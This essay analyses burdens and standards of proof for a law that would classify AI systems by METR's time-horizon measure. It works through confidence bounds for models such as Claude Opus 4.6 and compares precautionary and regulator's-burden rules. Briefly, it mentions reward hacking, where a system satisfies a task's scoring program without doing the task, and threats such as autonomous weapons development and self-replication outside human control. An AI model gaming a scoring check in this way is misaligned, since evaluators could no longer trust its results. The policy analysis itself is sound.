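# Burden and standard of proof for classifying AI systems against a time-horizon threshold

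## What a time-horizon line is and what it means to prove a system falls below it

A time-horizon line is a legal threshold that would sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by the length of task they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, however quickly a machine does. A law could leave systems with short horizons largely alone and impose licensing, restrictions or a ban on systems whose horizon exceeds a stated figure, such as eight hours. Evaluators can't measure a horizon directly, so they must estimate it from a sample of tasks. These estimates have wide error, and for many systems the results are consistent with a horizon on either side of the line. How the law treats those systems depends on who must prove which side they fall on, and how certain that proof must be.

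### Why a legislator might want such a line

Some AI policy proposals would allow only tools and narrow systems, meaning software that does bounded jobs under a person's direction. They would exclude general-purpose agents that can complete a long project alone. Officials enforcing such a rule would need a test for whether a particular product is a tool, and the time horizon is a candidate. Long projects require planning and recovery from mistakes, so the length of task a system can complete is some guide to how much it could do without a person. The acts that worry legislators most also tend to be long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which set out the measure for the evaluation nonprofit METR, gives as examples the autonomous development of chemical or biological weapons and self-replication outside human control.

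The usual alternative to a time-horizon threshold is one based on a quantity that officials can check more easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, mentions computing cost and numbers of users, and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". The European Union's AI Act ties a legal presumption to the amount of computation used to train a model. But computation is an input, and better methods can get more capability out of the same amount. The California report advises legislators to start from the outcome they want and to keep the power to replace the metric as well as the threshold number. That power would matter for a time-horizon line, since METR has had to extend its collection of tasks twice in under two years.

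Task length is also an incomplete measure of what the tool proposals target. A program that predicts protein shapes may replace months of laboratory work and still be a tool by almost anyone's definition. A time horizon is relevant to a system's autonomy but has little to do with its breadth, so a statute aimed at general-purpose agents would need a separate definition of "general".

A time-horizon line is best treated as a design for a law, and the questions of proof are the same whether or not a legislature has enacted one. Within AI regulation, the closest comparison is the compute threshold. Outside AI, the drafters of chemical, drug and workplace safety statutes long ago had to decide what happens when nobody can show that a product is safe or that it is dangerous.

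### How METR estimates a 50% time horizon

METR first assigns each task a length based on how long it takes a human. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. When it has no reliable human time, it mainly uses expert estimates. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

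In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described a version of its suite with about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), gives the example of building a three-by-three crossword and building a five-by-five one. A system that does well on one task in a family tends to do well on the others, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the family's size. Sixteen crossword tasks in one family therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

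Next, the AI system attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task; METR's current procedure, described on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check runs that look like reward hacking, where the system satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The system tested is a model together with a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR's staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks before the main test. The measured horizon therefore applies to a model in a particular setup, and a poor scaffold can make it misleadingly short for a capable model.

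METR then fits a curve to the passes and fails:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the task's human length, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is exactly 50%, which is why *h* is the 50% time horizon. For a system with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, the curve predicts about a 33% chance of success on an eight-hour task, 67% on a two-hour task, and 80% on a one-hour task.

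The 80% time horizon of this imaginary system is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times in real systems. A statute that names a number of hours but no success rate therefore leaves its line uncertain by a factor of four to six before anyone has run a test. From here on, "time horizon" without a percentage means the 50% figure.

The interval around the estimate comes from a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of tasks. Each round picks task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then resamples the tasks in each chosen family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and refits the curve to get a new horizon. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the horizons from thousands of rounds.

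*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the frontier if horizons double every four months, roughly their recent pace. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the suite held few tasks too hard for the model, and without failures an evaluator cannot tell where a system's ability stops. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

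METR has since added far longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. They are part of the November 2026 update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. AI systems have also improved. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week. The longer tasks should help place a system like Opus 4.6 on the scale, but the newest models may again be near the end of it, where there is the least evidence.

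Most of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which can often change an estimate by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's March note. Leaving out the few tasks that METR has made public cuts the Opus 4.6 estimate from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it below an eight-hour line. The interval does not count errors in the human task times; a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting them widens it by 14%. According to Kwa and colleagues, the errors run in the same direction for different models, since an easy suite raises every system's estimate. They therefore trust the trend more than any single model's figure. But a regulator needs the single figure, and cannot count on errors about one developer's system to cancel errors about another's.

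### What the number does not mean

According to METR, a 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by the time a person would need, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A law that capped how long an agent may run without supervision would be different, and simpler to police. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

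The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and models do worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. So a system may be above an eight-hour line for programming and far below it for work that depends on judgment. A statute that refers only to "tasks" doesn't specify which kind of work determines the system's classification.

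A time-horizon line also depends on whose hours the law counts. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, much like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor a full day might take a maintainer an hour, so a line at "eight hours of human work" would refer to very different tasks for the two groups.

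A 50% success rate can combine tasks a system always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with each multiple of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer's argument that a system is safely below the line because its horizon is only a tenth of the limit is stronger in some parts of the scale than in others.

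A statute can resolve several of these ambiguities by defining the success rate, the kind of task and the reference worker, but sampling error will remain. For legal purposes, a system's true horizon is the figure the prescribed method would give with unlimited tasks of the prescribed kind and unlimited runs. That figure determines whether the system is above or below the line, though a court or agency will only ever have an estimate of it.

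### Burdens and standards of proof

Courts have to decide cases on facts they cannot observe. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for running a red light and causing a crash. The cyclist has the burden of production, the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider the claim at all. Testimony from a witness who saw the red light is enough, but without any such evidence, the judge can end the case before it reaches the jury. Now suppose the driver brings a witness who says the light was green, and the jurors find the two witnesses equally believable. The cyclist loses, because the cyclist also has the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the decision-maker. The driver can win without convincing the jurors that the light was green, as long as they remain unconvinced that it was red.

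The standard of proof is how convinced the judge or jury must be, and US law has three usual levels. The cyclist's suit requires a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, which means more likely than not. If the driver responds that the cyclist staged the crash to collect insurance money, the driver is alleging fraud, and many states require clear and convincing evidence for that. Commentators often put this intermediate standard at a probability of about 75%, though courts fix no number. If the state prosecutes the driver for reckless driving, it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the most demanding of the three standards.

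The 95% in METR's interval measures something different from these three standards of proof. A test at 95% confidence errs in at most 5% of repeated uses, but this doesn't mean that its conclusion about a particular system has a 95% probability of being true. A lawyer who treats the confidence level as that probability can end up with a much stricter or looser rule than the legislature intended.

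### The two rules and the three states of the evidence

Under the precautionary rule, a system counts as above the line unless its developer proves to the required standard that it is below. Under the regulator's-burden rule, it counts as below unless the regulator proves to the required standard that it is above.

Both rules restrict a system if tests show to the required standard that it is above the line, and neither restricts it if they show that it is below. If the tests show neither, the precautionary rule restricts the system and the regulator's-burden rule does not. The measured horizons for which neither side can meet its standard form the undetermined band, and a more demanding standard widens it. With a 95% confidence standard and a line at eight hours, Opus 4.6 would fall inside the band because its confidence interval includes eight hours.

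The typical mistake under the precautionary rule is a false restriction, in which the law treats a system below the line as if it were above it. Under the regulator's-burden rule, it is a false clearance, in which a system above the line is classified as below it.

The two showings also require different kinds of evidence. A regulator trying to prove that a system is above the line can point to long tasks the system completed, which leaves the developer to argue that it had seen the answers in training or gamed the scoring. A developer trying to prove that a system is below the line has to establish a limit on what it can do, and the evidence for that limit is the system's failures. A failure may mean that the system cannot do the task, but it may also mean that the scaffold was poor, the computing budget was too small, or the testers stopped too soon. A developer who carries the burden of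 persuasion has to rule out those other explanations, and a narrow interval computed from the same runs does not rule them out.

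## Writing each rule as a statistical test

Statisticians deal with inconclusive evidence by choosing a default in advance, called the null hypothesis, and rejecting it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. In court, the burden of persuasion likewise determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, apply this parallel to audits of AI systems. In their framework, the null hypothesis states the legal presumption, and the party that wants to overturn it must supply the evidence. They use "presumption" to mean the outcome that holds when nobody proves anything, not the rebuttable presumption of trial law, where proof of one fact leads a court to assume another.

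### The two pairs of hypotheses

Let *H* be a system's true horizon and *L* the line. Cen and Alur write a legal requirement as a function that comes out at zero or less when a system complies. For a time-horizon line the function could be log *H* − log *L*, which is zero or less when the system is at or below the line. An auditor can then start from either default:

$$\text{Regulator's-burden rule:}\quad \text{null } H \le L, \qquad \text{alternative } H > L$$

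$$\text{Precautionary rule:}\quad \text{null } H > L, \qquad \text{alternative } H \le L$$

A test at 95% confidence limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis to 5%, but it does not put the same limit on the chance of failing to reject a false one. Swapping the hypotheses therefore changes which mistake the law controls.

| Rule | Default | What someone must prove | Error limited to 5% | Error without a limit |
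|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary rule | Above the line | The developer must prove *H* ≤ *L* | False clearance | False restriction |
| Regulator's-burden rule | Below the line | The regulator must prove *H* > *L* | False restriction | False clearance |

The 5% is the worst case, for systems almost exactly at the line. Under the precautionary rule, a system just above the line has about a 5% chance of clearance, and a system at ten times the line has almost none. Each test leaves the other kind of error uncapped, and its rate depends on how good the data are. If evaluators ran only three tasks, the precautionary test would still keep false clearances to 5%, but it would also restrict nearly every system that is truly below the line.

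An evaluator can run either test by comparing the line, *L*, with a one-sided 95% confidence bound. The regulator succeeds if the lower bound is above *L*, and the developer succeeds if the upper bound is below *L*. If *L* lies between the two bounds, neither party meets its standard and the default applies.

Cen and Alur add that any such test needs a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the system produces the data, because an error rate can't be calculated without one. So a time-horizon statute has to specify not only a number of hours and a confidence level, but also the shape of the curve, the weight of each task family, and the population of tasks that the test suite is supposed to represent. Otherwise two competent statisticians could apply the same 95% standard to the same passes and fails and disagree about whether the system crosses the threshold.

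### Why failing to prove "above" does not prove "below"

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's rules require auditors to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. They also require enough historical data for the audit to be "statistically significant", but, as Cen and Alur point out, they don't specify the null hypothesis.

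Suppose a tool selects six of ten men and four of ten women. A gap that size often arises by chance, so an auditor who starts by assuming the tool is fair has no grounds to reject that assumption. If the tool selects 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the rates are the same, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. An employer that hands over 20 records can therefore look better than one that hands over 2,000, even if both use the same tool. The smaller audit doesn't show that the tool is fair, because it had little chance of detecting a gap this size.

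A statistical test can reject a null hypothesis, but no amount of data can produce a significant result confirming one. If the null is "this tool is fair" and the tool is fair, the employer can get the significant result that the rules seem to require only through a false alarm. Reversing the null fixes this, provided the law specifies the largest acceptable gap. An auditor can't prove that two selection rates are exactly equal, but with enough data can prove that they differ by less than, say, five percentage points. A time-horizon threshold already has this form, since "below eight hours" covers a range of values and a system can be far enough below eight hours for someone to prove it.

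The same fallacy would be easy to commit with a time horizon. The best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours, but the system falls in the undetermined band for an eight-hour threshold. Its developer could therefore announce, accurately, that testing had not shown the horizon to exceed eight hours.

The default also affects how much evidence the auditor sees. Cen and Alur argue that a company has no incentive to disclose anything under a presumption of compliance, because the auditor needs evidence to overturn it, but gains by opening its records under a presumption of non-compliance. Their argument applies only partly to time horizons. Reversing the null to put the burden on the developer gives it a reason to pay for more tasks and runs, which narrow the interval. But the developer still has no reason to help the system do its best on them, because failures are the evidence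 that the system is below the threshold.

### Contaminated and clean sites: a manual with both defaults

US agencies that oversee radioactive sites have worked with both defaults. A company that closes a site where it handled radioactive material has to show that the remaining radioactivity is low enough for others to use the land or building. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and three other federal agencies wrote joint guidance for the final survey, and its second revision came out in July 2026 as EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026). The manual's worked example is a company that made small radioactive sources for classrooms and instrument calibration until 1993, and whose long-lived material was cobalt-60. Surveyors divide a site like this into areas called survey units, take measurements in each, and compare the results with a release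 limit.

Under the manual's Scenario A, which corresponds to the precautionary rule, surveyors presume that a unit exceeds the limit until the measurements show otherwise. Scenario B, which corresponds to the regulator's-burden rule, starts from the opposite presumption, that the unit meets the limit.

Scenario A is the normal choice. The EPA Science Advisory Board (2025), which reviewed the draft revision, supported adding Scenario B for cases where Scenario A is infeasible. According to EPA (2021), the agencies added Scenario B for sites where the release criterion is "no added radioactivity" or "indistinguishable from background". Soil and concrete are naturally slightly radioactive, so under such a criterion a perfectly clean site is exactly at the limit and cannot be below it. A 95% test that releases only sites measurably below the limit would fail that clean site 95 times in 100.

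Poor measurement costs the site owner money under Scenario A and may save the owner money under Scenario B. EPA warns that taking too few samples leads to unnecessary clean-up under Scenario A and "inadvertent release" of contaminated units under Scenario B. An owner under Scenario A can reduce the risk of needless clean-up by paying for more samples, or by cleaning the site further so that the remaining contamination is well under the limit and easier to distinguish from it.

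The manual expresses this trade-off as a ratio, Δ/σ, where σ is the spread of the measurements and Δ is the width of a "gray region" next to the limit. The planners accept a higher rate of error in this region because mistakes there do little harm. The number of samples needed rises steeply when the ratio falls below 1, and raising the ratio above about 3 reduces the number only slightly. In tests of this kind, halving Δ generally quadruples the number of samples needed. For an AI developer under the precautionary rule, the equivalent of extra clean-up is to release a weaker system, further below the threshold.

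Scenario B needs a safeguard against surveys with too little power, meaning too little chance of detecting a real problem. Planners using the manual choose acceptable rates for both errors before the survey and check its actual power against those targets afterwards. A time-horizon law that used the regulator's-burden rule would need a similar safeguard, such as a minimum number of long tasks. Without one, a negative result could come from a test that had almost no chance of detecting a system over the threshold.

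### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

Cotra reports March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that are enough to run both tests: an estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. Each party needs to rule out error in only one direction, so at a 95% standard it can leave out 5% at that end, which moves both bounds inwards.

Errors in a time-horizon estimate are multiplicative, so the calculation uses logarithms. The interval is also asymmetric, and a simple approximation treats each side as half of its own normal curve on the log scale. In a normal distribution, the two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the centre, and a one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors from the centre.

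For the lower bound, the distance from 12 down to 5.3 gives the standard error, and 1.645 of those standard errors give the bound:

$$\frac{\ln(12/5.3)}{1.96} = \frac{0.817}{1.96} = 0.417, \qquad 12 \times e^{-1.645 \times 0.417} \approx 6.0 \text{ hours}$$

For the upper bound, the same steps start from the distance between 12 and 66:

$$\frac{\ln(66/12)}{1.96} = \frac{1.705}{1.96} = 0.870, \qquad 12 \times e^{1.645 \times 0.870} \approx 50 \text{ hours}$$

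The regulator could prove that Opus 4.6 is above a five-hour threshold, and the developer could prove that it is below a 60-hour one. For any threshold between about 6 and 50 hours, neither side can prove its case, so the party with the burden of proof loses. A court that used the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours without adjusting it would hold each party to a 97.5% standard, probably without intending to.

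A legislature applies one fixed line to many systems, so it is useful to know which measured horizons would satisfy each party's burden. The lower bound for Opus 4.6 is about half the estimate, and the upper bound is about 4.2 times the estimate. If other systems' estimates had the same relative errors, a developer facing an eight-hour line could clear a system only if its measured horizon was under about 1.9 hours, and a regulator could restrict one only if its measured horizon was over about 16 hours. Systems between those values fall in the undetermined band. Moving the burden from the regulator to the developer would therefore lower the measured horizon at which restriction begins by a factor of about 8.

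A factor of 8 is three doublings. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the horizons of the most capable models now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, three doublings take about 11 months, so the most advanced systems would come under restriction roughly that much earlier if the developer had the burden of proof instead of the regulator. The doubling time is more robust than most of the numbers in this calculation. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about human task times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would move the 11 months by about one month.

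The width of the interval matters more. If the 95% interval ran from half the estimate to twice the estimate, the band for an eight-hour threshold would shrink to between about 4.5 and 14 hours, and shifting the burden of proof would change the date of restriction by about six months. Errors that the interval leaves out, such as those from the choice of curve, widen the band. A less demanding standard of proof would narrow it, and a more-likely-than-not standard would almost eliminate it.

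At 95% confidence, each test limits only one kind of misclassification to 5%. With measurement errors this wide, the other kind can be common even when the test works as designed. If a system's true horizon were half the line and its errors were like those for Opus 4.6, its developer would have about a 20% chance of proving that it is below the line, so the precautionary rule would wrongly restrict it about four times in five. With similar errors, a system at twice the line would have about an even chance of escaping restriction under the regulator's-burden rule.

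### How other models would fare

The calculation gives different results for stronger and weaker systems. METR originally estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. From that interval, the steps above give one-sided bounds of about 2.1 and 16 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the table uses an assumed interval of a factor of two in each direction, which METR describes as common. For GPT-6 Astra, the table uses 40 hours for the reported work week and assumed relative errors equal to those for Opus 4.6. Asterisks mark bounds based on an assumed interval.

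| System | Estimate | One-sided 95% bounds | 4-hour line | 8-hour line | 24-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 1.3 and 4.1 hours* | Undetermined | Below | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 2.1 and 16 hours | Undetermined | Undetermined | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 6.0 and 50 hours | Above | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 20 and 167 hours* | Above | Above | Undetermined |

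Half of the 12 results are undetermined. The regulator's-burden rule would restrict a system in three of the 12 cases and the precautionary rule in nine, based on the same test results. A legislature can't avoid undetermined results by choosing a different threshold, because a system that is clearly above or below one threshold can be undetermined at another. As systems improve, newer ones will fall in the undetermined range around whichever threshold it chooses.

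GPT-5's result is close enough to invite litigation, because its upper bound is 4.1 hours and a slightly narrower interval would put it below the four-hour line. The Opus 4.5 result has a different weakness. When METR published the estimate, it said it didn't think the high upper bound reflected the model's actual capabilities, because the suite had too few long tasks to bound the model confidently from above. METR's staff would have been surprised by a true horizon over 20 hours, but they based that judgment on their experience with the model, other benchmarks, and its performance on specific tasks. A statute that allows only the computed bound would exclude such expert judgment, so legislators who want to admit it would have to specify how much weight it carries.

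### When the line is beyond what the tasks can measure

An upper bound on a system's horizon comes from the tasks it fails. According to Cotra, the data behind the Opus 4.6 estimate included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. The 66-hour end of the interval is more than twice that length, so it comes from extending the fitted curve past the data.

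If a system passed every task, its estimated horizon would have no upper bound. Its results would fit a horizon of 100 hours, and 1,000 hours even better, because the curve predicts more success as the horizon grows. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applied to this suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

Suppose a law set its line at 100 hours and evaluators had only that suite. A developer whose system passed nearly every task could not prove that the system was below the line, even if its true horizon was 40 hours. The regulator could not prove that a stronger system was above the line either, because the suite contained no task close to that long. A high enough score might give a lower bound above 100 hours, but that bound would rely on extrapolating the curve far beyond the longest task. The outcome for systems this capable would therefore depend only on who bears the burden of proof,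 with the precautionary rule restricting all of them and the regulator's-burden rule restricting none. The tests would still work for weak systems, because one that fails most one-hour tasks is clearly below 100 hours.

Adding more tasks near the top of the suite helps, but many would be needed. Suppose two systems have true horizons of 40 and 80 hours, and success falls with task length as in METR's formula with a *β* of 1. They would then succeed on about 71% and 83% of 16-hour tasks. By the standard sample-size formula, telling the two systems apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 130 independent tasks of 16 hours, or about 90 of 40 hours. One person would need some 3,700 hours, or close to two years of full-time work, to complete each of the 40-hour tasks once, and METR prefers to time several people.

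The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 let its suite measure longer horizons, but at the current pace the best systems will soon reach the new limit. If a suite can measure horizons up to twice that of the best existing system, the best system will reach that limit in one doubling time, or about 3.6 months. In the title of their November report, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

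There may be too few suitable tasks to test very long horizons, because work that people could easily split up doesn't count as one long task. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer, and that many projects of several months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that is right, a threshold of several months could be untestable in principle, and the choice of who bears the burden of proof would determine whether all of the strongest systems are restricted.

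The radiation manual offers two possible responses. The first is to switch to Scenario B when nobody can satisfy Scenario A. This makes sense for a site whose limit is natural background, because there the clean sites are the ones that cannot pass. With time horizons, the systems that cannot pass are the ones that exhaust the test, so a similar switch would treat the most capable systems most leniently. The second response is to release the site with passive controls instead of without restrictions, which is one of several options the manual lists for surveys that can't meet their error limits within budget. An AI law could similarly create a conditional class for systems that neither party can show to be above or below the threshold.

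A legislature can also set the threshold well below the longest horizon that can be measured reliably. The margin must be large because, with errors like those for Opus 4.6, the regulator needs a measured horizon of about twice the threshold to prove a violation. METR considered measurements above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable, so proving a violation of any threshold above eight hours would have depended on such measurements.

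## Deciding which side should carry the burden

Test results cannot settle how the law should treat a system in the undetermined band, so a legislature has to assign the burden of persuasion based mainly on who can get the evidence and which mistake does more harm.

### Arguments for the precautionary rule

A developer has the model, the training records and the logs of every internal test. It can run its system on new tasks for little more than the price of the computing, while a regulator must first get access and funding. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points to high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the developer or manufacturer carries the burden of proof. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a 2023 forum post, Akash objects to assuming that a model is safe until an evaluation team finds a danger. Akash expects developers to have more money, expertise and access than independent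 auditors, and thinks evaluations may never be good enough to catch nearly all the serious risks.

Developers have better access to the evidence, but the size of this advantage varies. A small firm that adapts another company's open-weight model, for example, has neither the training records nor the original test logs. A statute can also require developers to hand over logs and run the regulator's tests, whichever side carries the burden of persuasion. That would remove much of the developer's advantage, but the law would still need a rule for who loses when the complete evidence is inconclusive.

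A false clearance may also be impossible to undo. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a false restriction can end as soon as someone produces a better test. Akash gives the most extreme version of this argument, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be a far greater loss than getting safe AI years or decades later.

A system with a nine-hour horizon is probably not much more dangerous than one with a seven-hour horizon, even if the threshold lies between them. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an agency can order its withdrawal, although this can't undo damage already done. Restrictions can also do permanent harm, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. The irreversibility argument is therefore strongest when a developer plans to release the weights of a system that could be far above the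 threshold.

Another argument is that developers should not benefit from withholding evidence that the regulator needs, as they can when nothing requires them to disclose it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) addresses a similar problem in liability law. It proposes that when someone reports a harm, a developer that keeps its practices closed should have to prove that its model did not cause the harm. A developer that registered with a public body how it trains and runs its models would instead be assessed against a recognized standard. A classification law could similarly put the burden on the regulator only for developers that hand over full test records.

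### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) treats the burden of proof as a way to reduce the cost of lawsuits. In the model, both parties know what the evidence shows, and the evidence is enough to settle the dispute. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports that party's case. The other party presents nothing, because presenting evidence would cost money without improving its result. The expected cost of giving a party the burden is therefore that party's cost of presenting the evidence multiplied by the probability that the evidence supports its case.

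For a time-horizon line, let *p* be the probability that a system is above the line, and let *c* with a subscript R or D be the cost of presenting the evidence for the regulator or the developer. The regulator should carry the burden if

$$p \times c_R < (1-p) \times c_D$$

If the evidence costs the regulator twice as much as the developer, the regulator should still carry the burden as long as *p* is below one third. Developers' cheaper access to evidence is not enough reason to put the burden on them, because a precautionary rule covering every AI product would make many developers of weak systems pay to prove that their systems fall below the threshold, even when this is already obvious.

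The probability that a system is above the line depends on what the decision-maker already knows. Suppose only 5% of systems are above the line and the regulator's costs are again double. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter to find models that need closer scrutiny. If 95% of the systems above the line exceed a compute threshold and only 5% of those below it do, a system that exceeds the threshold has a 50% chance of being above the line. The developer should then carry the burden for that system, and the regulator should keep it for systems that don't exceed the threshold.

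US tax practice already departs from the usual allocation for reasons of cost. According to Hay and Spier, the taxpayer generally carries the burden when the Internal Revenue Service claims unpaid income tax in tax court, because taxpayers have better access to evidence about their own finances.

The model also implies that a developer's silence is informative only if the developer carries the burden, because then only a developer with bad results stays silent. If the regulator carries it, a developer stays silent whether its results are good or bad. In practice, a silent developer might also have inconclusive results, or might lack the money to get results at all.

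Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. They assume that the evidence settles the dispute, so in their model the right side wins whoever has the burden, and the burden affects only the cost. In the undetermined band, the evidence does not settle the dispute, so who wins depends on who has the burden. Their account therefore helps decide who should run and pay for the tests, but not who should lose when the tests are inconclusive.

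Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, instead considers how lawsuits affect what people do before any dispute arises. He finds that when the contested issue is one party's conduct, a lawsuit affects incentives most if the other party bears the burden of proof. A system's time horizon depends partly on how capable its developer chooses to make it, so this finding favours putting the burden on the regulator.

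How far it carries over depends on the size of the change a developer would make. The table gives a system's approximate chance of avoiding restriction at a 95% standard, assuming errors like those for Claude Opus 4.6.

| True horizon | Precautionary rule | Regulator's-burden rule |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the line | 1% | 50% |
| Half the line | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| A tenth of the line | 98% | Nearly 100% |

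A developer that reduced a system's horizon from twice the line to half the line would gain about 50 percentage points under the regulator's-burden rule but only about 19 under the precautionary rule. This agrees with Sanchirico's finding. If the developer instead reduced the horizon to a tenth of the line, it would gain about 97 points under the precautionary rule and still about 50 under the regulator's-burden rule. A legislature therefore has a reason to choose the precautionary rule if it wants developers to stay well clear of the line, and the regulator's-burden rule if it only wants them not to cross it.

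### Arguments for the regulator's burden

A common principle of government is that the state should justify stopping people from doing something they would otherwise be free to do. Also, if an agency can restrict a system merely because the evidence is inconclusive, it has little reason to investigate or to pay for better tests. Under the precautionary rule, an agency that let its task suite go out of date would restrict more systems. Regulators, like developers, should not benefit from failing to provide evidence.

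Small developers may also be unable to afford the proof. A test that can distinguish a 40-hour horizon from an 80-hour one takes roughly 3,700 hours of human work, which at an assumed $100 an hour would cost about $370,000 before anyone tests an AI system. But developers can share a task suite, and if a public body builds it, each developer pays only for its own runs. Most small developers also have systems so weak that a few short tasks would show they are below the threshold. A small firm that adapts a powerful open-weight model is in a harder position, because its system is near the threshold but it lacks the budget of the company that trained the model.

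The most serious objection is that a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A commenter on Akash's post argued that people who want to ban AI development should say so. Nobody knows what a proof of a model's safety would look like, the commenter wrote, so a literal reading of the requirement would stop all development. A looser reading might lead to a six-thousand-page filing that only large companies could prepare, or to proof of some narrow point with little bearing on safety.

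One commenter in the thread replied that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt is quite different from banning development. Another supported putting the burden on developers but preferred to call it a "burden of evidence". This commenter expected that, in practice, a company would report how much effort it had put into adversarial testing and that it had found no problems. Akash had also asked for evidence that a government body could review, and conceded that there was no concrete answer yet on what evidence would be enough.

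The critic asked whether any existing AI system could meet the requirement. Asking for evidence instead of certainty answers the critic only if it is possible to obtain enough evidence. With an eight-hour line and a 95% standard, GPT-5 would pass under the error assumed earlier and Opus 4.6 would not. With a 100-hour line and only METR's older suite, no very strong system could pass, whatever its true horizon. For a time-horizon line, a legislature can check before it votes which existing systems could pass. If none of the strong ones could, it should debate the law as a ban on strong systems. Koessler and colleagues note that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, another reason "below eight hours" is a more workable requirement than "safe".

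*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a broader version of the objection. No one can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm. A law that demands such a guarantee for AI models would therefore have to ban direct use of the models and allow access only through a controlled service. Companies with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

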